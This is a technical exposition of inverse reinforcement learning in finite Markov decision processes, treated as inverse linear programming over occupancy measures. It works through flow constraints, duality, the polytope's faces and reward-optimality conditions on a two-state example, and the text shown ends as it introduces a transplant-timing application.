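# Inverse reinforcement learning in finite Markov decision processes as inverse linear programming over occupancy measures

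## Markov decision processes, linear programs and the inverse question

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer chooses a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees the behaviour, assumes it is optimal for some reward function, and tries to recover that function. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, points out that this problem has been studied both by machine learning researchers and by structural econometricians who work on what they call dynamic discrete choice. Operations researchers study their own version, inverse optimisation, in which an observer knows the solution of an optimisation problem and wants to find its objective.

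If an environment has finitely many states and actions, and the observer knows how it responds to each action, then choosing the best behaviour amounts to solving a linear program. Inferring the reward is then a case of inverse linear programming, in which the observer looks for an objective that makes the observed behaviour optimal.

### Processes, policies and values

A finite Markov decision process is a model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world with some chance in it. It consists of

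- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward r(s,a) for each state-action pair;
- a start distribution μ0, which gives the probability of beginning in each state;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1.

At each step the agent observes the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward received t steps from now is discounted by a factor of γ^t.

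A stationary policy π assigns to each state the probabilities π(a|s) with which the agent takes each action there, and these stay the same at every step. The policy is deterministic if it puts all the probability in each state on a single action. Its value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π. Splitting off the first step gives one linear equation for each state:

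V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · [ r(s,a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · V^π(s′) ]

To compare whole policies one needs a single number, the return, which averages the values over the start distribution. He and Cevher (2023), in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, scale it by 1 − γ:

J(π) = (1 − γ) · Σ_s μ0(s) · V^π(s)

The weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1 − γ), so scaling by 1 − γ gives a return of 1 to a policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step. An optimal policy is one with the highest return. Etesami, in *Computational Methods for MDPs*, recalls the standard result that some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal, and that its value V* solves the Bellman optimality equation, V*(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · V*(s′) ].

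One more quantity does most of the work later. Take any potential V, meaning any assignment of a number to each state, whether or not those numbers are the values of a policy. The advantage of an action relative to V is

δ_V(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′) − V(s)

When V is the value of a policy π, the advantage is the gain from taking a once in state s and following π from then on. The Bellman optimality equation then has a short form: V* is the potential for which the largest advantage in every state is exactly zero. A policy that takes only zero-advantage actions relative to V* is optimal. (If the agent can never reach some state, its behaviour there makes no difference to the return.)

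### A process with two states

The example for all the derivations has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions. "Stay" always keeps the agent in its current state, and "move" always takes it to the other state. The discount factor is 1/2, and the agent starts in each state with probability 1/2. Vectors over state-action pairs use the order (1 stay, 1 move, 2 stay, 2 move).

The observer starts with a prior reward r̂ = (1, 0, 0.6, 0), which gives 1 for staying in state 1, 0.6 for staying in state 2, and 0 for moving from either state. The observer then watches an expert, the agent whose reward the observer wants to infer, move in state 1 and stay in state 2.

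For calculation it helps to have the process as two matrices with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each state. The matrix E copies a state's number to both of its actions, and P holds the transition probabilities:

| Pair | Row of E | Row of P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 stay | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 move | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 stay | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 2 move | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The advantages are then δ_V = r + γPV − EV, all four at once.

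There are only four deterministic policies, so we can solve the value equations for each by hand. Under the prior reward, the solutions are as follows.

| Policy | V(1) | V(2) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay in 1, stay in 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| stay in 1, move in 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| move in 1, stay in 2 (the expert) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| move in 1, move in 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the prior reward r̂, the expert's return is only 0.45, while staying put everywhere returns 0.8. The advantages relative to the expert's own value are (0.7, 0, 0, −0.9). The first entry is what the expert would gain by staying once in state 1 and then returning to its usual policy. So either the expert is making a mistake or the prior reward is wrong, and basic inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the reward is wrong.

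### Linear programs and their duals

A linear program is the problem of maximising (or minimising) a linear function of several variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. A convenient standard form is

maximise c·x subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0

where x is the vector of unknowns, c the objective vector, and A and b hold the constraints. Any x that satisfies the constraints is feasible. If the feasible points form a bounded set, that set is a polytope, a flat-sided body such as a polygon or a cube, possibly in many dimensions. A vertex is a corner of it, a point that does not lie strictly between two other points of the polytope. A face is the set of all points that maximise some linear objective. In a square the faces are the four corners, the four edges and the square itself, since every point maximises the objective that is zero everywhere. A linear program over a non-empty polytope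 always has an optimal vertex, and when two vertices tie for the best value, every point on the segment between them ties as well.

Every linear program has a partner, its dual. For the standard form above, the dual has one variable for each equation in Ax = b:

minimise b·y subject to Aᵀy ≥ c

Any feasible y gives a ceiling on what any feasible x can achieve. To see this, subtract the two objectives and substitute b = Ax:

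b·y − c·x = Σ_j x_j · [ (Aᵀy)_j − c_j ]

Every factor on the right is zero or positive, so the difference, called the duality gap, is never negative. By strong duality, if the original program has an optimal solution, so does the dual, and the gap between their optimal values is zero. A sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so x and y are both optimal exactly when, for every j, either x_j = 0 or (Aᵀy)_j = c_j. This condition is called complementary slackness.

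As a small example, an agent divides one unit of effort between two options worth 1 and 0.6 per unit. The feasible points, with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0, form a line segment with two vertices. The dual minimizes a single variable y subject to y ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0.6, so its optimum is y = 1. The duality gap equals the value the agent loses by its choice, which is zero if it puts all its effort into the better option and 0.4 if it puts all its effort into the worse one.

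### Running a linear program backwards

Suppose the agent in the toy case puts everything into the second option, and the observer wants to find worths c₁ and c₂ that make this choice optimal. Complementary slackness requires a y equal to c₂ and no smaller than c₁. Such a y exists exactly when c₂ ≥ c₁.

According to Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, geophysicists were the first to study inverse problems, and mathematical programmers became interested in them through an application to earthquakes. Burton and Toint (1992), in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, model a geological zone as a network of cells in which each link has an unknown transmission time. Stations on the surface record when the first waves arrive. The analyst starts from rough transmission times and finds the adjustment with the smallest sum of squared changes that makes the paths the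 waves took the fastest ones. In their other application, road planners have a cost for each stretch of road and see drivers take routes that do not minimise these costs. The mathematics is the same in both, but the assumption that the observed path is optimal is much better supported for waves than for drivers.

One example in Burton and Toint's paper is a network with eight nodes and thirteen one-way links, where link j costs j. The prescribed route uses links 1, 5, 12 and 13 and costs 31, while the cheapest route between the same endpoints uses links 1, 2, 3 and 7 and costs 13. The routes share link 1, so the gap of 18 comes from the other six links. Taken alone, this comparison calls for lowering the cost of each of the three unshared links on the prescribed route by 3 and raising the cost of each of the three on the other route by 3. But the prescribed route must cost no more than any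 alternative, and the number of alternatives can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Burton and Toint therefore compute shortest paths to find an alternative that is still cheaper, adjust the costs, and repeat.

Explaining a policy by comparing it with every alternative also becomes impractical as the number of states grows. A process with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, which is over a million. Duality makes it unnecessary to go through them. Zhang and Liu (1996) posed the inverse problem for general linear programs, which is to adjust the cost coefficients as little as possible so that a known feasible solution becomes optimal. They built their method on the optimality conditions and continued this work in *A further study on inverse linear programming problems* (1999).

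Ahuja and Orlin gave the problem its general statement. Take a linear program with a cost vector c, and a feasible point x⁰ that may or may not be optimal. A cost vector d is "inverse feasible" if x⁰ is optimal under d. The task is to find, among all inverse feasible vectors, one that is nearest to c. They work with a minimisation and allow upper and lower bounds on each variable. In the standard form used here, with maximisation and no upper bounds, their condition becomes this: a new objective c′ makes x⁰ optimal exactly when some vector y satisfies

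(Aᵀy)_j ≥ c′_j for every j, with equality wherever x⁰_j > 0

The vector y is also unknown, so the observer looks for c′ and y together. The condition is linear in the pair and gives one linear inequality for each variable of the original program. Ahuja and Orlin prove that the inverse of a linear program is another linear program when "nearest" means the smallest total change or the smallest maximum change.

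x⁰ need not be observed. In one application they describe, x⁰ is the traffic flow a planner would like to see, and the change in costs is a set of tolls that leads drivers to produce it. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in their survey *Inverse Optimization*, distinguish such design problems from estimation problems, where the decisions are data and the analyst wants to recover the preferences behind them. They also distinguish methods that require the decisions to be exactly optimal from methods that accept an imperfect fit and penalise it. The exact methods come first here because the others build on them.

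### Which rewards explain a policy

Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace the inverse question to control engineering, where Kalman posed the inverse problem of optimal control in 1964 and solved it for systems with a one-dimensional input. The slides credit Ng and Russell with the first formulation for Markov decision processes. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) takes a policy and a process whose reward is missing, and characterises the set of all rewards for which the policy is optimal. It gives two algorithms for the case where the entire policy is known, and a third for the more realistic case where only a finite set of recorded trajectories is available.

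Their main worry is what they call degeneracy, meaning that many rewards explain the expert. In the running example, the reward (0, 0, 0.6, 0) explains the expert because the advantages relative to the expert's value are (−0.3, 0, 0, −0.9). None is positive, so no deviation does better. Doubling that reward doubles the advantages and leaves the optimal choices unchanged. The reward that is zero everywhere explains the expert and any other behaviour, because all policies tie under it. More data of the same kind does not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell with observing in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed, and note that the reward is not identifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

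Ng and Russell use heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy is clearly better than the alternatives. Ahuja and Orlin's formulation instead starts from a prior objective vector and changes it as little as possible. Applying this to rewards means treating the policy as the feasible point x⁰, the reward as the objective vector, and r̂ as the vector to stay near.

The return is not a linear function of the policy's probabilities, which is an obstacle to this substitution. Suppose an agent in the running example always stays in state 2, and in state 1 tosses a fair coin between staying and moving. Under the prior reward its value in state 1 solves V(1) = ½(1 + ½V(1)) + ½(0.6), which gives 16/15, and its return is about 0.567. The two deterministic policies that this policy mixes have returns of 0.8 and 0.45, whose average is 0.625. The mixed policy's return is lower than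 this average because the agent tosses the coin again at every visit to state 1, and a single "move" takes it out of that state for good. A linear program over policies therefore needs variables other than the action probabilities, and the discounted frequencies with which a policy visits each state-action pair are suitable.

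## The polytope of occupancy measures

An agent follows a policy π from the start distribution μ0. Its occupancy measure d has one entry for each state-action pair:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Here t = 0, 1, 2, …, and the factor 1 − γ makes the entries sum to one. Equivalently, if the process ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, then d(s,a) is the probability that the agent's last action is a, taken in state s. Summing over actions gives the state occupancy ρ(s) = Σ_a d(s,a), which an observer can measure without seeing the actions.

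The expert in the running example starts in state 1 half the time, and then it moves out at once and never returns. The pair "1 move" therefore gets weight only from step 0, and that weight is 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. The rest of the time the expert stays in state 2, so its occupancy measure is (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0).

### Counting visits

An agent can be in state s′ either because it started there or because it arrived there from the step before. Starts contribute (1 − γ)·μ0(s′) to the state occupancy. For arrivals, the probability of being in s′ at step t + 1 is the sum, over all pairs (s,a), of the probability of that pair at step t times P(s′|s,a). Multiplying by (1 − γ)·γ^(t+1) and adding up over t gives γ times the same sum with d in place of the probabilities. Together:

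Σ_a d(s′,a) = (1 − γ) · μ0(s′) + γ · Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) · d(s,a)

These equations, one for each state, are the flow constraints. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) derives them slightly differently, by computing the discounted frequency of every transition from one state to another and then comparing departures from each state with arrivals in it.

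The matrices E and P shorten the notation. Eᵀd adds up the actions in each state and Pᵀd adds up the arrivals, so the constraints become

(E − γP)ᵀd = (1 − γ)μ0, with d ≥ 0

which is the form that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) use in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the example this is a pair of equations:

½·d(1,stay) + d(1,move) − ½·d(2,move) = ¼

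½·d(2,stay) + d(2,move) − ½·d(1,move) = ¼

The expert's vector passes both. In the second equation, for instance, 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4.

The count did not require a stationary policy. If an agent remembers its whole past and changes its rule from step to step, its occupancy measure still satisfies the flow constraints, because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

### From frequencies back to a policy

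Now suppose someone writes down a non-negative vector d that satisfies the flow constraints, without having any policy in mind. Adding the equations over all states shows that its total D satisfies D = (1 − γ) + γD, so D = 1. Next, define a policy by normalising d in each state:

π(a|s) = d(s,a)/ρ(s) where ρ(s) > 0, and any probabilities at all where ρ(s) = 0

In both cases d(s,a) = ρ(s)·π(a|s). Substituting this into the flow constraints leaves equations in ρ alone:

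ρ(s′) = (1 − γ) · μ0(s′) + γ · Σ_s P_π(s′|s) · ρ(s), where P_π(s′|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · P(s′|s,a)

The true state occupancy of π also solves these equations, by the count above, so it is enough to show that the solution is unique. If there were two solutions, their difference z would satisfy z(s′) = γ·Σ_s P_π(s′|s)·z(s) for every s′. Taking absolute values and summing over s′ gives Σ_s |z(s)| ≤ γ·Σ_s |z(s)|. Since γ < 1, z must be zero. Hence ρ is the state occupancy of π, and d is its occupancy measure.

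The set Φ of non-negative solutions of the flow constraints is therefore exactly the set of occupancy measures that policies can produce. It is a polytope because linear equations and inequalities define it and every entry of a solution lies between 0 and 1.

Together the two directions also show that memory does not let the agent achieve any new occupancy measures. Suppose an agent in the example always stays in state 2, and tosses a fair coin once, before the first step, to decide whether it will always stay in state 1 or always move out of it. Its occupancy measure is the average of the measures of the two deterministic policies, (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0), which is (1/4, 1/8, 5/8, 0). Its return under the prior reward is also the average of their returns, 0.625. Normalising the averaged measure in state 1 gives a stationary policy that stays there with probability (1/4)/(3/8)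 = 2/3 and has the same occupancy measure and return.

The agent of the previous section, which tosses a fair coin at every visit to state 1, has the occupancy measure (1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0). This is one third of the first vector plus two thirds of the second, so the agent's return falls short of the average. The occupancy measures of both agents lie on the segment between those of the two deterministic policies, at different points. Müller and Montúfar give a formula for the position, in which a policy that stays in state 1 with probability λ has weight λ/(2 − λ) on the policy that always stays.

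### Planning as a linear program

The return is (1 − γ) times the expected discounted sum of rewards. Collecting the terms of that sum by state-action pair, instead of by time, gives

J(π) = Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) · d(s,a) = r·d

The return is linear in d, although it is not linear in the action probabilities. Finding the best policy is thus the linear program

maximise r·d subject to (E − γP)ᵀd = (1 − γ)μ0 and d ≥ 0

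followed by a normalisation in each state to read off the policy. A process with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 unknowns and 10 equations here, against more than a million deterministic policies. Extra requirements are also easy to add when they concern long-run frequencies. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, study agents that must keep the discounted totals of several further signals above set thresholds, and each threshold adds a single linear inequality to the program. Such an inequality can force a stationary policy to randomise. If a rule in the example caps the weight on staying in state 1 at 1/4, the best return under the prior reward is 0.625, and the only stationary policy that reaches it is the one that stays in state 1 with probability 2/3 and always stays in state 2.

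Linear programming over occupancy measures came from inventory control. In *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, a Cowles Foundation discussion paper, Manne introduced unknowns x_ij for the joint probability that the state is i and the decision is j. The published version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), suggested the method as a possible numerical alternative to dynamic programming, though Manne found the link between the two fields interesting whether or not it saved any computing. He minimised the average cost per period without discounting. The initial-distribution term then drops out of the flow constraints, which no longer imply that the entries sum to one, so the program needs this as a separate constraint. Derman (1962) showed for several control problems that the optimal rules belong to a restricted class and can be found by linear programming.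 d'Epenoux (1963), in *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*, combined Manne's approach with Ronald Howard's dynamic programming. For the discounted program, papers today mostly cite Section 6.9 of Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes.

The dual has one variable V(s) for each flow constraint. For any d in Φ and any potential V, the expression V·[(1 − γ)μ0 − (E − γP)ᵀd] is zero, because the bracket is zero. Adding it to r·d and regrouping gives

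r·d = (1 − γ) · μ0·V + Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) · δ_V(s,a)

where δ_V = r + γPV − EV is the advantage relative to V. The return of every policy is thus a number that does not depend on the policy, plus the average advantage of the actions it takes. If V leaves no action with a positive advantage, the first term is a ceiling on every policy's return. The dual program looks for the lowest such ceiling:

minimise (1 − γ) · μ0·V subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′) for every s and a

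This follows from the general form of the dual with c = r, A = (E − γP)ᵀ and b = (1 − γ)μ0. Which program is called the primal is a convention. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, call the program over V the primal and the program over d the dual, as do several other papers on reward learning.

The optimal value function V* solves the dual. If V meets the constraints, replacing each V(s) by the largest right-hand side for that state raises no value, and the new V still meets the constraints. Repeating this step converges to V*, so every feasible V is at least as large as V* in every state. Since V* is itself feasible, it minimises the objective for any start distribution. It is the only minimiser if every state has positive start probability; *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point for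 any strictly positive weighting of the states.

Under the prior reward, the forward program in the example maximises d(1,stay) + 0.6·d(2,stay). The dual minimises ¼·V(1) + ¼·V(2), and its optimal value is 0.8, at V* = (2, 1.2). The policy that stays in both states attains this value, since 1/2 + 0.6/2 = 0.8.

### Corners, edges and faces

Suppose every state has positive start probability. The flow constraints then force ρ(s) ≥ (1 − γ)·μ0(s) > 0 under every policy. We can therefore always normalise by ρ(s), so each point of Φ belongs to exactly one stationary policy. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the same inequality in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* to bound the positive entries of an expert's occupancy measure from below.

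Φ lies in a space with |S||A| coordinates and satisfies |S| linearly independent equations. To see the independence, suppose a combination of the equations with weights V vanished. Then V(s) would equal γ times an average of V for every state and action, so the largest absolute value in V would be at most γ times itself, and V would be zero. The solutions therefore have |S|·|A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. Φ has the same dimension because the uniform policy gives every state-action pair positive weight, and small shifts from its occupancy measure in any direction that respects the equations leave all entries positive. In the example, Φ has 2·(2 − 1) = 2 dimensions inside a four-dimensional space. With 10 states and 4 actions, it has 30 dimensions.

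Permitting at least one action in each state and forbidding the rest defines a face of the polytope. The face consists of the occupancy measures d that put no weight on forbidden state-action pairs, which are exactly the maximisers of the reward that is 0 on permitted pairs and −1 on forbidden ones. Every face arises in this way, because the identity above with V = V* shows that, for any reward, the optimal occupancy measures are the ones that avoid every action with a negative advantage. Deleting the forbidden actions leaves a smaller Markov decision process, and the dimension count for that process gives the dimension of the face, which is the sum over states of one less than the number of permitted actions.

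A vertex is a face of dimension zero, so it allows only one action in each state. The vertices of Φ are therefore exactly the occupancy measures of the |A|^|S| deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses a result from planning instead to prove that every vertex belongs to a deterministic policy. Each vertex is the unique maximiser of some reward, and every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so the vertex must be that policy's occupancy measure. Conversely, a linear program over a polytope has an optimal vertex, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a note in the same 1960 issue as Manne's article, used the properties of linear programs to prove this for his model.

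An edge has dimension one, so it allows two actions in one state and one action in every other state. Two neighbouring vertices therefore differ in one state's action. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves the same for average costs, assuming that each policy settles into a single recurring set of states. Each vertex of Φ has |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours, and in any linear program a vertex is optimal if none of its neighbours does better. In the process with 10 states and 4 actions, 30 comparisons are enough to determine whether a deterministic policy is optimal.

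The example has four vertices.

| Policy | d (1 stay, 1 move, 2 stay, 2 move) | Return under r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| stay in 1, stay in 2 | (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) | 0.80 |
| move in 1, stay in 2 (the expert) | (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0) | 0.45 |
| stay in 1, move in 2 | (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4) | 0.75 |
| move in 1, move in 2 | (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) | 0 |

The coordinates x = d(1,stay) and y = d(2,stay) are enough to draw Φ, because the flow constraints determine the other two entries, d(1,move) = 1/2 − 2x/3 − y/3 and d(2,move) = 1/2 − x/3 − 2y/3. All four entries are non-negative when x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, 2x + y ≤ 3/2 and x + 2y ≤ 3/2. These inequalities define a quadrilateral with corners (1/2, 1/2), (0, 3/4), (3/4, 0) and (0, 0), in the order of the table. Along each side, the agent's action in one state is fixed. The prior reward is x + 0.6y, which is largest at (1/2, 1/2). The expert is at (0, 3/4), next to the corners for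 the policy that always stays and the policy that always moves. Under this reward, always staying does better than the expert and always moving does worse.

The support of a policy's occupancy measure determines the smallest face containing that measure, which is the face that permits exactly the actions the policy uses. The exact probabilities determine only where on that face the measure lies. If an agent randomises in state 1 and always stays in state 2, its occupancy measure lies inside the edge between the first two rows of the table. If it randomises in both states, the measure lies in the interior of the quadrilateral. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) similarly describes the face generated by an occupancy measure in absorbing models, where the process eventually ends, in terms of the model's parameters.

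Müller and Montúfar show that the faces of Φ correspond one to one with the faces of the set of stationary policies, with the same dimensions and neighbours. In the example, the policies form a square, with the probability of staying in state 1 on one axis and the probability of staying in state 2 on the other, and Φ is a distorted copy of that square. Lines along which the policy changes in only one state stay straight, but other lines can bend. For example, a policy that tosses a fair coin in both states is halfway between the expert and the policy that does the opposite in each state. Its occupancy measure is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), while the midpoint of those two policies' occupancy measures is (3/8, 1/8, 3/8, 1/8).

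### States the agent never visits

Policies no longer match points of Φ one to one when a policy can avoid a state entirely. Suppose the agent in the example always starts in state 1. If it stays there, it never reaches state 2, and its occupancy measure is (1, 0, 0, 0) whatever it would have done in state 2. The expert's measure becomes (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0), and that of the policy that always moves becomes (0, 2/3, 0, 1/3). Φ is now a triangle. Each vertex still comes from a deterministic policy, but (1, 0, 0, 0) comes from two of the four. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) describes the same loss of vertices in processes that stop after a fixed number of steps.

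The triangle still has two dimensions. Müller and Montúfar's dimension formula requires only that some policy give every action positive probability and visit every state. Even if some states have zero start probability, the one-to-one match holds when γ and every transition probability are positive, because every policy then visits every state.

Solving the forward program for this start distribution, under the prior reward, gives (1, 0, 0, 0), which does not determine a policy in state 2. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assign equal probabilities to all actions there and point out that the choice is arbitrary. It does not affect the return from μ0, though it would matter to an agent that was in state 2. The dual also leaves V(2) undetermined, because its objective contains only V(1), which must be 2, and any V(2) from 1.2 to 4 satisfies the constraints. Similarly, an observer cannot tell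 from an expert's occupancy measure what the expert would do in a state it never visits.

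## When an observed occupancy measure is optimal

An observer who knows the expert's occupancy measure d_E can test a candidate reward r by solving the forward linear program and checking whether any policy returns more than r·d_E. That handles one reward at a time. Describing all the rewards that pass requires a condition on r that the observer can write down without solving the program first, and duality supplies it. A reward r makes d_E optimal exactly when some potential V satisfies

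V(s) − γ · Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′) ≥ r(s,a) for every s and a, with equality wherever d_E(s,a) > 0

The advantage δ_V is never positive, and it is zero on the support of d_E, the state-action pairs to which d_E gives positive weight.

The proof needs only the identity from the previous section, which holds for every potential V and every d in Φ:

r·d = (1 − γ) · μ0·V + Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) · δ_V(s,a)

Suppose first that some V meets the condition. For any d in Φ, no term of the sum is positive, so r·d is at most (1 − γ)·μ0·V. For d_E, every term is zero because either d_E(s,a) or δ_V(s,a) is zero. The expert therefore attains this bound, and no policy does better.

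Now suppose that d_E is optimal under r, and let V be V*, the optimal value function for r. By the Bellman optimality equation, no action has a positive advantage relative to V*. Because the expert is optimal, its return is (1 − γ)·μ0·V*. The identity then gives Σ d_E(s,a)·δ_V*(s,a) = 0. Every term in this sum is zero or negative, so every term must be zero, and V* meets the condition.

The second half of the proof also shows that if any potential works, V* does, so the observer only needs to check V*. In the running example, V* under the prior reward is (2, 1.2), and the advantages relative to it are (0, −1.4, 0, −0.2). None is positive, but the expert moves in state 1, and that action has an advantage of −1.4 when it must be zero. Since V* fails, every other potential fails too. Relative to the expert's own value function, the expert's actions have zero advantage, but staying in state 1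 has a positive advantage, so that potential fails.

The condition is still linear when the observer treats both r and V as unknown. A process with 10 states and 4 actions has 50 unknowns (40 rewards and 10 potentials) and 40 conditions, one for each state-action pair. If the expert follows a deterministic policy and visits every state, 10 of the conditions are equations.

The condition depends on d_E only through its support. The agent that tosses a coin once, before the first step, and the agent that tosses one at every visit to state 1 have different occupancy measures with the same support, so both are optimal for exactly the same rewards.

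### The condition as a zero duality gap

Setting d = d_E in the identity and rearranging gives

(1 − γ) · μ0·V − r·d_E = Σ_{s,a} d_E(s,a) · [ −δ_V(s,a) ]

The left side is the duality gap between V and d_E. If V satisfies the constraints of the dual program, no term on the right is negative, so the gap is zero exactly when every term is zero. This gives a second form of the result. A reward explains the expert exactly when some V with V(s) − γ·Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′) ≥ r(s,a) for all pairs also satisfies

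(1 − γ) · μ0·V = r·d_E

Any potential that works in one form works in the other. Under the prior reward, the smallest gap over dual-feasible potentials is 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35. The whole gap comes from the pair "1 move", where the expert puts weight 1/4 on an action with advantage −1.4.

Chan and colleagues give the same argument for linear programs in general. They add that the choice between the two forms hardly matters when the analyst requires an exact fit, but that each form suggests a different way of measuring misfit when the analyst does not. Checking complementary slackness requires only a list of the actions the expert takes, while computing the gap requires their frequencies and combines all the equalities into a single equation. Kim and colleagues build their framework for learning rewards from recorded trajectories on the zero-gap form, which they can relax by allowing a small positive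 gap.

### Ng and Russell's matrix inequality

Both forms contain the unknown V. If the expert visits every state, the equalities determine V, and the observer can eliminate it.

Let π be the expert's policy, P_π the transition matrix between states under that policy, and r_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)·r(s,a) the average reward the expert collects in state s. In each state the equality holds for every action the expert takes. Averaging these equalities with weights π(a|s) gives V = r_π + γP_πV, which has a single solution:

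V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π

This is the expert's value function. The inverse exists for the same reason that the flow constraints have only one solution for a given policy.

Next, for an action a, let r_a list its reward in every state, and let P_a be the transition matrix for an agent that takes a everywhere. The remaining inequalities are V ≥ r_a + γP_aV, one block of them for each action. Writing V as r_π + γP_πV on the left and substituting the solution gives

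(r_π − r_a) + γ(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π ≥ 0 for every action a

Entry s of the left side is the value the expert would lose by taking a once in state s and then returning to its usual policy. The inequalities no longer contain V and are linear in the reward alone.

To go back from this form to the original condition, we take V to be the expert's value function. The inequalities are then immediate. The equalities hold because, in each state, the losses are nonnegative and average to zero under the expert's action probabilities, so every action the expert takes has zero loss. The argument covers both deterministic and randomising experts, although the equalities are a severe restriction for randomising experts.

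*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats a narrower case, in which the reward R(s) depends only on the state and the expert's policy is deterministic. Relabelling the actions in each state lets one call the expert's choice a₁ everywhere. All actions in a state now earn the same reward, so r_π − r_a vanishes, and dividing by γ leaves Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁

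Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a short derivation of the optimality condition. The expert's action must maximise R(s) plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Since R(s) is the same for every action, the expert's action must maximise the expected value of the next state.

In the running example, relabelling turns the two actions into "go to state 2", which the expert always chooses, and "go to state 1". Both rows of P_a₁ are (0, 1) and both rows of P_a₂ are (1, 0). The inverse matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), and multiplying out gives R(2) − R(1) ≥ 0 in each state. A state-only reward therefore explains the expert's behaviour exactly when it is at least as high in state 2 as in state 1. Ng and Russell's restriction to state-only rewards rules out the possibility that the expert simply likes moving.

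### Ahuja and Orlin's conditions, term by term

The same result follows from inverse linear programming alone. The dual in Ahuja and Orlin's original formulation has a multiplier π_i for each constraint, λ_j for each lower bound and φ_j for each upper bound. For a given point x⁰, they group the variables by whether x⁰_j is at its lower bound, at its upper bound or strictly between them, and state a condition for each group.

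Two of their symbols have different meanings in this report. Their d is the new cost vector, which the table below writes as c′ to avoid confusion with the occupancy measure, and their π is a multiplier, not a policy.

| Inverse linear program | Markov decision process |
|---|---|
| variable x_j with lower bound 0 | occupancy d(s,a) |
| new cost c′_j | −r(s,a) |
| constraint i, binding at x⁰ | flow constraint of state s |
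| multiplier π_i | −V(s) |
| x⁰_j at its lower bound: Σ_i a_ij·π_i + λ_j = c′_j with λ_j ≥ 0 | action the expert never takes: V(s) − γ·Σ_s′ P(s′\|s,a)·V(s′) exceeds r(s,a) by λ ≥ 0 |
| x⁰_j strictly between its bounds: Σ_i a_ij·π_i = c′_j | action the expert takes: V(s) − γ·Σ_s′ P(s′\|s,a)·V(s′) = r(s,a) |
| x⁰_j at its upper bound: Σ_i a_ij·π_i − φ_j = c′_j with φ_j ≥ 0 | does not occur |

The minus signs appear because maximising r·d is written as minimising −r·d. The last row is empty because the flow constraints already keep every entry of d at or below one, so the planning program needs no upper bounds.

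Ahuja and Orlin also require each π_i to be non-negative, and to be zero wherever its constraint has slack at x⁰. Neither restriction applies to V, because the flow constraints are equations. An equation is equivalent to two opposite inequalities, each with its own non-negative multiplier, and the difference between the two multipliers can have either sign. Ahuja and Orlin remark that an equality constraint always counts as binding, so every state has a potential, even one the expert never enters.

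The multiplier λ_j is the reduced cost of the unused action and equals −δ_V(s,a). If V is the expert's value function, an observer who has found a pair (r, V) can compute how far each unused action is from being worth taking.

### A patient's choice of transplant date

Erkin, Bailey and colleagues (2010), in *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences*, applied this kind of reasoning to medicine. Health economists often want to know how patients value life in different states of health, and measure this in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Erkin et al. note that asking patients directly means asking abstract questions, which has significant drawbacks. The alternative is to infer the values from what patients do.

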